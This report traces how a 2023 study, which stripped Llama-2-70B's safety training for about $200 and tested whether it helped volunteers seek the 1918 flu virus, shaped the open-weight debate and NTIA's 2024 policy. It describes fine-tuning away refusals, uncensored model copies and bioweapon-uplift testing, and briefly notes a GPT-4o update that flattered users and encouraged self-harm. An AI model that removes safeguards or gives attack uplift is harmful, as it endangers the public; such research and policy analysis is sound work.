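# The influence of Anjali Gopal's pandemic-agents study on the 2023–2024 open-weight debate

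## What did the study test, find and recommend?

Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing catastrophic pandemics, studied whether releasing future AI language models to the public would give many people access to pathogens capable of starting a pandemic. Their preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) appeared on 25 October 2023, five days before the White House issued an executive order on AI. The researchers removed the safeguards from Llama-2-70B, a language model that Meta had put online that summer for anyone to download. They then had 17 people try to learn from it how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. Based on the results, they argued that companies that release such models should pay for the catastrophes that follow.

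### Weights, safeguards and fine-tuning

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well. After that, the weights determine how the model responds to what a user types. Llama-2-70B is named for its roughly 70 billion weights. Some companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send it questions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Meta published the weights of Llama 2, which makes it an open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and modify it, and Meta can't see what they do with it.

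Companies that worry about misuse train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they may also run separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, catalogues these safeguards and finds fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard an open-weight model. A filter is a separate program, so a user with a private copy of the model can leave it off. Refusal is trained into the weights, so removing it takes a little more effort.

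Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model at a small fraction of the original cost. Most of it is mundane; a firm might fine-tune a general model to handle the firm's paperwork better. But the process that taught a model to refuse requests can also teach it to stop refusing. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), even common, harmless training data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

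A developer also can't take back a model after publishing its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, describes this as having "no undo button". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and went back to the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published and which users were downloading more than three million times a month. It could have stopped distributing the file, but copies people had already downloaded would still have worked. A developer can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to install it, and anyone who deliberately removed the safeguards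 has no reason to.

Gopal and her co-authors were particularly concerned about future models because a company can correct a misjudgment about a model on its own servers, but not about one it has already released. It therefore needs to consider the risks before release.

### Whose study it was

People tend to call the paper Gopal's because her name comes first. She came to the subject from biosecurity. *Ms Anjali Gopal*, her profile on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy website, describes a bioengineer with a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, who had worked on detecting new outbreaks through sewage and on decontaminating protective equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. She had also held biosecurity fellowships at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Council on Strategic Risks, and was a research scientist at MIT at the time of the profile.

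According to the contributions statement at the end of the paper, Gopal conceived the study with Esvelt, Nathan Helm-Burger and Lennart Justen. She organised the experiments with Justen and Emily Soice, and Soice ran the event. Helm-Burger did the fine-tuning and kept the models running. Esvelt, an MIT biologist, worked out what a successful participant would have to discover and wrote the checklist for judging how far each one got. He also wrote the first draft of the paper, including its policy argument, and all nine authors edited it.

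Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with large programmes in both biosecurity and AI risk, funded the study. It followed an earlier 2023 preprint by Soice, Esvelt and others on whether language models could "democratize access" to biotechnology that people can use for harm as well as good. SecureBio lists the study just above that preprint on its AI programme page, *AI and Biotechnology Risks*. The October study added a focus on published weights.

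### The hackathon

In what Gopal's team called a hackathon, 17 participants each spent one to three hours trying to find out how to obtain and release the reconstructed 1918 virus. They typed requests into two versions of Llama-2-70B side by side: "Base", which had Meta's safeguards in place, and "Spicy", which the team had fine-tuned to remove them.

Participants were told to be open about their pretended wish to do harm, though a real attacker would be unlikely to announce it. The authors wanted to learn about a future model with safeguards that work every time, but nobody had one to test. Safeguards in 2023 were patchy, and users could often get past them by disguising the purpose of a question. If participants had been allowed to disguise their requests, the results would have reflected the weaknesses of Meta's safety training that year. But even Llama 2 could recognise a plainly murderous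 request, so the Base model would respond to such requests much as a reliably safeguarded model would respond to subtler ones. The Spicy model then showed what happens when someone with the weights removes that protection.

Comparing a model trained to refuse with a copy whose refusals have been trained out is a neat solution, but it makes part of the outcome almost certain, because the copy will answer questions the original refuses. The open question was how useful those answers were.

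The authors chose the 1918 virus to keep the exercise safe. Scientists had published their reconstruction of it in 2005, so the study would not draw attention to an unknown danger. The authors also thought it unlikely to cause a new pandemic, because many people now have some immunity to it. They based this judgment on research into the immune response shared by the 1918 virus and the related strain that spread in 2009, and on conversations with virologists, immunologists and epidemiologists. They left the detailed chat logs out of the paper, printing only selected answers, and offered more to readers who could show a legitimate interest.

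### What happened

Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instructions closely. The Base model almost always refused their requests. All but one participant found the Spicy model much more helpful. Among other tasks, it summarised scientific papers, suggested search terms and estimated a budget.

No participant came away with enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close. The abstract describes the same result more strongly, reporting that Spicy gave "some participants" nearly all the key information they needed. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the abstract would not learn that every participant fell short.

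Much of the participants' trouble came from Llama 2, which made things up, including scientific facts and references. They lost considerable time following these up. Where participants got stuck, Gopal and her co-authors later questioned Spicy themselves to see whether it could have supplied what was missing. They concluded that it could skilfully take a user along the easiest route in about half an hour, provided that the user could recognise and ignore the wrong answers. Gopal and her co-authors could do that because they knew the field, but the paper's concern is with people who don't. The half-hour figure is therefore evidence of what the model contained, but little evidence of what a novice could get out of it.

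The study's most solid figure is the roughly $200 it cost to remove the safeguards from Llama-2-70B, a model that had cost about $5 million to train. The study also cited two other teams that had recently stripped the safety training from open-weight models.

The study had no comparison group of participants who attempted the same task with a search engine and a library but no AI model, and critics attacked this omission within days. Without such a group, nobody can say how much Spicy added to what a determined person could find anyway, which is now usually called marginal risk. The Base model does not substitute for this group, because a participant it turned away learned nothing from it, whereas a person with a search engine learns quite a lot. The authors wrote that the relevant information was available online and in print.

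### From Llama 2 to future models

Gopal and her co-authors found that removing the safeguards was cheap, that the altered model would help people who said they intended to kill, and that its help was substantial but unreliable. Nobody handled a virus or did laboratory work for the study. The rest of the argument is extrapolation, which they acknowledged fairly openly. They conceded that current models had arguably not reached the point at which free distribution does more harm than good, but wrote without qualification that "future models will."

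Esvelt and his colleagues argued that a language model is valuable less for any particular fact than as a tutor that can explain an unfamiliar field, judge whether an idea is feasible and help when a plan goes wrong. If such a tutor makes honest biologists more productive, they reasoned, it will presumably do the same for somebody planning an attack. They expected models to keep improving and to make up less. If the weights are public, they argued, somebody will remove the safeguards for very little money, and everyone will then have access to what the paper calls an "amoral" expert tutor. They had long campaigned for openness in science and had written open-source software themselves, and they wrote that they "profoundly regret" the findings. But they added that societies do not give the public nuclear reactors to tinker with, even though outside tinkering might well improve the reactors.

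The prediction about progress has held up well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, so downloadable models will probably soon be able to do whatever companies' private models can do today.

Both versions of the abstract apply the conclusion to released models "no matter how robustly safeguarded", which assumes that safeguards are added to a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Researchers have since tried to keep that knowledge out, for example by filtering dangerous material from training data. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has markedly reduced some models' knowledge of biological risks, although one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss did not work. The protection seems to last when filtering removes a whole domain of science or engineering, but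 not when it targets a niche topic or a simple tendency such as toxicity. Gopal later co-authored a 2024 paper on "unlearning", which means training a model to lose specific hazardous knowledge. None of this refutes the 2023 claim. Casper and colleagues write that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that the practical aim is to make this burdensome. Making it burdensome would still weaken the argument for "widespread access", which relied on the job being cheap, at $200.

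### The revision of 1 November

A week after the first version, the authors posted a second that shifted the paper's emphasis from the present to the future. They changed "the weights of large language models" in the title to "the weights of future large language models". They also changed the question in the abstract from whether the spread of model weights would help "future malicious actors" to inflict mass death to whether it would help malicious actors to exploit "more capable future models".

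Gopal and colleagues also revised the conclusion. They had first written that releasing the weights of "advanced foundation models" would spread "knowledge sufficient to acquire pandemic agents and other biological weapons". A foundation model is a large model that serves as the basis for many applications, and an ordinary reader in October 2023 could easily have taken Llama 2 for an advanced one. The second version refers instead to "future, more capable foundation models", which rules out that reading. It also replaces "knowledge" with "capabilities", and being able to do something is more than knowing about it. The revision therefore claims less about existing models and, if anything, slightly more about future ones.

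One of the authors had acknowledged, in reply to a critic, that the paper did not distinguish clearly enough between current and future models. The experiment was the same in both versions.

### Liability and insurance

The policy section starts from a gap that Gopal and her coauthors saw in European law. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and the draft contained language meant to make whoever releases a model liable for the foreseeable harm it causes. Some governments wanted to exempt open-source models, but the authors thought the provision would fail even without an exemption. If a terrorist used a Spicy version of some future model to start a pandemic, liability would probably fall on the unknown person who had tuned and published that version. That person could not compensate the victims, and the company that trained the original model would owe nothing.

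They proposed a narrow law in place of a broad one. Lawmakers would begin by defining a catastrophe in terms of deaths, economic damage or some mixture of the two, perhaps as a fraction of the toll of Covid-19. Below that threshold nothing would change. Above it, a developer whose model weights had got out would be liable if the model had contributed to the disaster, directly or indirectly, and whoever had actually committed the act. The catastrophe would have to be foreseeable, which requires evidence that the risk was known beforehand. (A paper like this one would presumably help to supply that evidence.)

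Gopal and her co-authors based their liability proposal on the nuclear industry, where plant owners are liable for the damage their plants cause, regardless of fault. They described their version as less severe and left open whether to cap liability, as the United States does for nuclear operators under the Price-Anderson Act.

Liability alone would not achieve much, since a developer can go bankrupt long before it has paid for a pandemic. The scheme therefore also makes insurance compulsory, with severe criminal penalties for going without. Insurers that might have to pay for a catastrophe would want to know how likely one is, and developers seeking low premiums would hire the best outside evaluators they could find to reassure them. The law would not need to specify the tests. A model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing extra to insure, while one that could tutor a bioterrorist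 might cost a fortune. Insurers would find these premiums hard to set, however, because they usually rely on past claims, and there are none for AI-assisted pandemics. They would have to rely almost entirely on evaluations that barely existed in 2023. Gopal and her co-authors acknowledged that the scheme depended on standardised tests of capability and safety.

The duty would apply to leaks and thefts as well as deliberate releases, whether the thief was an employee or an outside hacker. A company that never meant to publish its weights would therefore need insurance too, and would have a financial reason to guard them. The scheme would not apply to harm done through a closed model whose weights never left the company.

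The paper is less clear about whether dangerous releases should be insured or banned. Just before the insurance proposal, it calls avoiding the spread of weights "the only way" to prevent a future in which people can abuse AI to cause mass harm. Taken literally, that is an argument for a ban. Insurance would let anyone who can afford the premium release a model, although for a capable enough model the premium might amount to a ban in practice. Government advisers were still weighing the liability question almost three years later. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biosecurity, devotes an appendix to liability for the biological risks of AI models.

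## How did the press, biosecurity groups and defenders of open models use the study?

Two trade sites that report on AI covered the study soon after it appeared, and both overstated its results. The Decoder's *Open-source language models could simplify bioterrorism, study finds* reported that "several participants", including some who knew no virology, had come very close to their goal. The study itself, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), reported that one participant came very close and none succeeded. DailyAI's *Could releasing LLM weights lead to the next pandemic?* (2023) gave the impression that the participants as a group had nearly all the steps after three hours. Neither article mentioned that every participant fell short, that the model's invented references had wasted a lot of their time,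 or that the study had no comparison group. Both writers had read past the abstract, since one quoted the liability proposal and the other the sample prompt.

Some caveats did appear in the press coverage. The Decoder raised the objection that people could gather the same information without a language model, and gave the authors' answer. DailyAI wrote that defenders of open models might say you could have "just Googled it", if a little more slowly, and ended by asking whether the experiment was fear-mongering.

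The Decoder also collected reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, tweeted "This is not good." Nikki Teran, a geneticist, concluded that developers shouldn't publish model weights. The article didn't mention that Gopal's team had thanked Teran for comments on the paper. The Decoder contrasted these reactions with the views of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, the company whose model the team had altered. LeCun thought people were overstating such risks and worried more about regulation that would leave a few corporations in control of AI.

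No major newspaper is known to have reported on the study, though some may have. Three weeks after the preprint, the news site Semafor covered the same debate without mentioning the study. In that article, *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, Matsakis (2023) found too little evidence that language models would increase the risk of bioterrorism, especially compared with a search engine, and looked forward to results from RAND, a US policy research organisation.

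### Two claims in one paper

On 1 November 2023 Jeff Kaufman, who worked at SecureBio with some of the authors, posted a friendly criticism of the paper on a personal blog. In *Public Weights?* (2023), Kaufman wrote that it seemed unclear which of two points the paper was making: that publishing a model's weights lets other people remove its safeguards, or that current models without safeguards already help people towards causing a pandemic.

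Kaufman thought the study demonstrated the first claim pretty well, since anyone who has the weights can reverse the training, however thorough it was. Gopal and her co-authors noted that someone had published an "uncensored" version of a smaller Llama 2 model within two days of Meta's release. By August 2026, Casper and colleagues could point to thousands of open-weight models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

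For the second claim, Kaufman wanted a follow-up with a comparison group. The team could have asked the model dangerous questions themselves if they had only wanted to know whether it would answer, Kaufman pointed out, but by running a hackathon they appeared to be testing whether it could teach people. Even a comparison group would be imperfect, because somebody outside a hackathon can take a biology class, read textbooks or pay an expert. Kaufman guessed that people without a language model would do quite a bit worse, but bettors in a prediction market put the chance of that at only 17%.

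People who used the study mostly relied on one claim or the other, often without saying which. Teran's advice not to publish weights requires only the first claim and a belief that models will become dangerous. DailyAI's remark that building guardrails into an open model now seemed "a little silly" also follows from the first claim. DailyAI's sentence about participants getting nearly all the steps relies on the second, as does The Decoder's headline.

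There is much less evidence that biosecurity and AI-safety groups used the study. No 2023 or 2024 report by a group other than SecureBio has turned up that relies on it for either claim. Researchers who later ran experiments on the same question cited the earlier preprint by Soice, Esvelt and others instead. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the RAND study that Matsakis was waiting for, cites the preprint as an example of the discussions and concerns that prompted the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites it twice, once as an example of a public study with human participants, which the October hackathon also was.

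The clearest citations came from people who doubted the study's conclusions. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) list it with other works arguing that widely available weights would help malicious actors make biological weapons. They cite it again for the narrower point that open models can generate accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but add that the same information is on the internet.

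### The missing comparison

1a3orn, an anonymous technology blogger, had made that objection on the forum LessWrong within days of the preprint. The paper did not compare what the altered model told participants with what they could have learned from Google or other sources. 1a3orn also noticed that the team had trained the model further on virology papers, a step that neither the abstract nor the summary mentioned. Gopal's team replied that they had expected this extra training to help but it hadn't, and they added the negative result to the paper.

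When others suggested that people with only Google might do badly, 1a3orn answered that Google alone was the wrong baseline. A would-be attacker can also watch tutorials, search the literature, buy textbooks, take a genetic engineering class, hire a struggling biologist and ask an ordinary safeguarded chatbot to explain biology. Decisions about open models should therefore depend on how much an unsafeguarded model adds to these resources. 1a3orn guessed that it adds very little and might get somebody through the first five hours of a 5,000-hour project. 1a3orn also objected in principle that a language model helps people to understand things in general, whereas publishing instructions for a weapon spreads dangerous knowledge directly. An argument against helping people to understand things in general would be hard to keep from applying to science degrees as well.

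In a longer post, *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that favoured banning powerful open models, and found that none supported the paper's conclusion well. Matsakis recommended the post to Semafor's readers, so the criticism of this kind of evidence reached a general news audience that may never have heard of the hackathon.

One of the study's authors, posting as a g and not speaking for the whole team, replied to the post at length and conceded a good deal. The team had discussed including a comparison group with Google access before the experiment but decided against it "for various reasons". The author agreed that without such a group, it "does not follow from the paper" that current open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts. This amounts to withdrawing Kaufman's second claim. The author also accepted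 that the team might have made its argument about future models without running an experiment, but thought a hackathon with non-experts made the point clearer to policymakers.

Gopal and her co-authors still held that ease of access matters even when the information is public. In the paper they argued that people routinely ask language models for things they could look up, because a model simplifies the material and saves them from reading many web pages. They added that someone who can quickly find out whether an idea is feasible may pursue a plan they would otherwise have dropped. "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior," they wrote. On the forum, the user a g returned to the paper's argument about expert tutors and asked whether sceptics would bet on language models having roughly no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons should be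 different.

This is a good challenge to anyone who thinks models are useless, but a weaker one to 1a3orn, who accepted that models help at the start of a project. If the danger lies in persistence and speed, an experiment still needs a comparison group to measure whether people with a model start more often, give up less and finish sooner than people without one. The hackathon lasted only one to three hours, which was too short to show that.

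### The marginal-risk framework

Academics turned the forum's objection into a checklist. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a December 2023 brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), called marginal risk "the critical question" and described the evidence for it as quite limited. It also warned that liability for downstream harm, which Gopal and her co-authors had proposed, would probably hurt open-model developers disproportionately.

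Kapoor and 24 co-authors followed in early 2024 with a six-step framework borrowed from computer security. Most were academics, but others came from Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative, all of which had a stake in openness. They applied the framework to seven studies of different kinds of misuse, and chose the hackathon study to represent biosecurity.

| Step | What an analysis should establish | What Kapoor and colleagues found in the hackathon study |
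|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and how | Clear: untrained individuals could obtain and create pandemic pathogens |
| Existing risk | How serious the threat is without open models | Absent |
| Existing defences | What already stands in an attacker's way | Partial: covers scarce skills and existing immunity, but not controls on buying materials |
| Marginal risk | What open models add | Absent: no comparison with the internet, and no evidence on how well closed models' safeguards hold |
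| Ease of defence | How society could counter the added risk | Absent: proposes liability and insurance without evidence that they would work |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Absent: no analysis of how capabilities might develop |

Gopal's study clearly covered one of the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues looked for, partially covered another and omitted four. Six of the seven studies they assessed were incomplete. They added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't show on its own that open models increase the risk to society.

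The verdict on marginal risk is hard to rebut, and it covers more than the lack of a comparison group using Google. An open model can also add risk beyond that of closed models, and how much it adds depends on how easily people can talk a closed model out of refusing. Gopal and her colleagues wrote that the Base model had the same capabilities as the Spicy one, and that a user who worked hard enough could draw them out. The two models therefore differed in the effort required, which the study did not measure.

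The last two verdicts seem a little harsh. Kapoor and colleagues complain of a lack of evidence that liability and insurance would work against well-resourced attackers, but those measures are meant to influence developers. And Gopal and her co-authors did state their main assumption, that models would keep improving and make up less, though they didn't examine what would follow if it were wrong.

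The marginal-risk framework also has a weakness in arguments about the future, because it measures each release against what already exists, and that baseline rises with every release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large increase in overall risk. A series of open models, each only slightly more capable than the last, could pass the test every time and still lead to the outcome Gopal and her co-authors feared. Other researchers have not done much better than they did at the comparisons the framework calls for. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, most evaluations of open models still don't compare them systematically with existing tools and closed models.

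### What controlled studies found

In January 2024, RAND published the first large study with a comparison group. Mouton and colleagues put researchers into 12 teams of three, each playing malicious actors in one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. For each scenario, one team could use only the internet, and the other two could also use one of two unnamed chatbots. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack. Experts in biology and in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

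The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the chatbot teams 3.30. If chatbots had no effect, a difference of 0.22 points or more would still occur nearly two times in three (p = 0.64). No team produced a plan good enough to carry out. DailyAI, which had reported the hackathon in strong terms, also reported this result and Mouton's caution that future models might close the gap.

The study had only four internet-only teams, so it could have detected only a large effect, and a team's members seem to have mattered more than its software. The best plan came from an extra team skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards. The quality of its biology came from diligent reading of the scientific literature, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that the literature was perhaps the more worrying resource. However, fewer experts scored that plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered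 the other scores. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, added that RAND may have overstated its result when it concluded that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, since the study covered only planning.

The biggest limitation of RAND's study for judging the hackathon's argument is that its chatbots had their safeguards on. One refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The other answered more, but working around its safeguards slowed its users down. Gopal and her co-authors were studying what happens when such safeguards are removed, so a null result with a chatbot that keeps refusing is weak evidence against them.

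Opinion stayed divided afterwards, even within RAND. A December 2024 review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, found that the available scientific evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. RAND then published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users. Its argument concerned what models can do and used no comparison group.

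Hong and colleagues tested the question in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks.

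Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference was just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty was wide, from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

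The trial also had less statistical power than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a smaller one that would still be worrying.

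In the trial's secondary results, people with language models were more likely to start tasks, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. They also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. This is roughly what one would expect from the authors' reply about ease, and it also fits 1a3orn's guess that the advantage is greatest early on. But the participants were paid volunteers with assigned tasks, so the trial can't show whether easier access would tempt anyone to begin.

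SecureBio eventually took part in the kind of comparison Kaufman had asked for. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), a study by researchers at SecureBio, the data company Scale AI and two universities, gave novices computer-based biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores, novices with models beat experts working without AI. The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so the novices were not getting full use of them. Like the hackathon, the study tested only whether people could answer questions, not whether they could do the work by hand, as Hong's did. The evidence on answering questions now supports the hackathon's findings much more than it did in 2023.

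Neither RAND's study nor Hong's directly tests their claim about future open-weight models. RAND used safeguarded chatbots from the summer of 2023. Hong and colleagues came closer by switching off the separate safety filters, but they used closed models that nobody could fine-tune for the purpose, and they supplied the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find. Their models are still a fair stand-in for what people can download now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading open models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so open models have probably caught up with the closed models of mid-2025.

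In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI came closest to a direct test of the 2023 claim. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers made the model as capable in biology as they could, then compared it with existing open and closed models, partly on tests from SecureBio. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models of either kind came within five points of a human expert's estimated score. By the marginal-risk standard, these results favoured release, since people could already download similar models. But OpenAI tested only models, whereas a direct test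 would compare novices using a current open-weight model with its safeguards removed to novices using the internet and ordinary chatbots.

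## Did the study shape the 2023 executive order or NTIA's 2024 inquiry?

Gopal and her co-authors submitted their preprint on 25 October 2023, five days before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI, so the published study is unlikely to have influenced the order's text. But the order also started an inquiry into open-weight models that ran until July 2024, long enough for the study to have an effect, though there is little documentary evidence that it did. At least one public comment cited the study, and NTIA quoted that comment without naming the study.

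### Biological risk in the order

The agency was the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. Its final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), reproduces the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The definition covers a general model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The definition's first example is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model meets the definition even if its developer includes safeguards.

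This sounds a lot like the hackathon study, which also concerned non-experts, biological weapons and easily modified models. But these ideas were already circulating. A report on open-sourcing capable models by Elizabeth Seger and others had come out a few weeks earlier, and NTIA later cited it for the point that people who have the weights can remove safety features. Soice, Esvelt and others had posted their preprint on chatbots and biotechnology in June. Officials could have read that preprint or heard from its authors before the hackathon results came out, but that possibility isn't evidence that they were influenced.

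In section 4.6 of the order, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, and to send the president a report with policy recommendations. The task went to NTIA. The government had not yet decided whether to restrict the release of weights.

### The consultation

NTIA's request for comment appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February, with comments due by 27 March. It begins with the benefits of open models: small businesses and universities can build on models they could not afford to train, and outside experts can inspect them. The first 22 footnotes include Seger's report and the Stanford brief on marginal risk, but not the hackathon study. As evidence of misuse, NTIA cited research in which the same hostile prompts drew objectionable content from both open models and closed ones such as ChatGPT, which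 if anything makes open models look less distinctive.

NTIA received 332 comments, and its final report quoted many commenters, including Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla, who wanted the agency to focus on marginal risk. GitHub, which hosts software code, thought the available evidence did not justify government restrictions. Databricks, a data and AI company, wanted developers to be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level".

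Other commenters were more wary. Anthony Barrett recommended releasing models in stages and publishing the weights only if earlier, restricted access had revealed no substantial harm. OpenAI described how it had disrupted state-linked hackers who were misusing its models, and pointed out that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines.

### How Johns Hopkins used the study

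The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, dated 27 March 2024, cites the study twice. The Center works on biosecurity, and Gopal had held a fellowship there.

The Center first cited the study to show that outsiders can remove safeguards at modest expense. It said MIT researchers had spent only $200 to make Llama-2-70B answer virology questions from a user who had announced a planned attack. Gopal and colleagues explain that the $200 was instead the cost of making Spicyboros, an uncensored version of Llama 2 that other developers had built to ignore its safety training. Gopal's team started from that model and spent about $20 training it further on virology papers. The correction helps the Center's argument, because it means that making the uncensored model did not require a biosecurity team's expertise.

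The Center's second citation is a caveat that none of the small studies so far had measured how much a model deliberately trained on relevant material, such as the virology literature, would add to the development of biological weapons. The hackathon's altered model had received this kind of training, but the Center explained in footnote 24 that Gopal and her colleagues "did not formally evaluate its efficacy" or compare its help with that of the internet alone.

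The Center therefore treated the study much as Kaufman had on his blog. It shared Gopal and her coauthors' worries about the future and accepted their point about safeguards, but it did not accept the hackathon as a measurement.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security conceded that existing language models did not seem to help substantially with planning an attack. It cited RAND's study and an OpenAI experiment in which people with GPT-4 did not do significantly better than people with only a search engine. But experts with GPT-4 had scored higher on all five measures, and the Center took this as a hint that better models might really help. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it is weak support for the forecast, though not evidence against it. The Center also expected automated laboratories to reduce the need for practical skill. It concluded that the United States should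 plan for more capable models "rather than wait".

This is close to the reasoning in the hackathon paper, but the Center asked for less. It wanted rules for AI that makes it substantially easier to bring back pandemic-capable viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or to create new ones. It also wanted the government to develop tests for both dangers and consider mandatory limits where the risks of open access to a model exceed the benefits. Vaccine developers and others with good reason could still have access.

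The Center also discussed export controls, which can apply to technical information shared within the United States as well as to goods sent abroad. The government has occasionally used them to stop people from publishing software, and the Commerce Department could conceivably use them to stop developers from publishing weights. Civil-society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had warned against broad controls. The Center wanted the government to prepare narrow ones but not impose them yet.

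### What NTIA cited instead

In its July 2024 report, NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, because the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled out a future need for them. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks grew.

None of the 286 endnotes in NTIA's report names the hackathon study. As evidence that removing safeguards costs little, NTIA cited *BadLlama*, a paper by Gade and others dated 31 October 2023, six days after Gopal's preprint. Gade's team had removed the safety training from a smaller Llama 2 model for less than $200. *BadLlama* supports the same point without relying on the hackathon, though NTIA didn't explain its choice. NTIA cited RAND's study four times on the risks to public safety.

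In an endnote on the case for restricting models trained on biological data, NTIA's staff quoted the sentence from the Johns Hopkins comment about what the small studies had failed to test. The quotation includes a stray "24", the number of the comment's footnote about Gopal's hackathon. The staff also quoted other parts of the comment, including its remarks on marginal risk and export controls. Somebody at NTIA had therefore probably seen the study's name, but in a footnote explaining why the study did not fill a gap in the evidence.

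Gopal, Helm-Burger, Justen and Esvelt also worked on *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which lists Gopal third among more than 50 authors. The benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions that test indirectly for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores well isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows.

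The researchers also used the questions to test an unlearning method. They altered a model's internal activity when it processed hazardous text, while keeping its activity on harmless text close to the original. Afterwards the model did much worse on the hazardous questions but kept most of its general ability.

NTIA cited the paper when it discussed whether developers could weaken a model's dangerous knowledge before releasing the weights. It found that nobody yet understood well how safeguards compared, and that closed models might keep a significant advantage. Li and colleagues give some support for this view, since they present unlearning mainly as something a company can do to a closed model before customers use it, and warn that users can restore knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data.

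NTIA cited work on a related problem by four of the hackathon's authors, but this is not evidence that it relied on the hackathon itself. The current version of the paper, revised since NTIA cited it, mentions the hackathon in half a sentence as a source for the concern that language models may help people procure pathogens.

### Acting before or after the evidence

NTIA agreed with much of the study's argument, including that removing safeguards from an open model is cheap and that releasing weights is irreversible. It also recognised that this irreversibility is a problem for policy because researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

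Gopal and her co-authors, who extrapolated from Llama 2, saw this as a reason to legislate early. NTIA thought models were changing too fast for this kind of extrapolation. It argued that a model's marginal risk would be extremely difficult to measure even with a perfect forecast of what the model could do.

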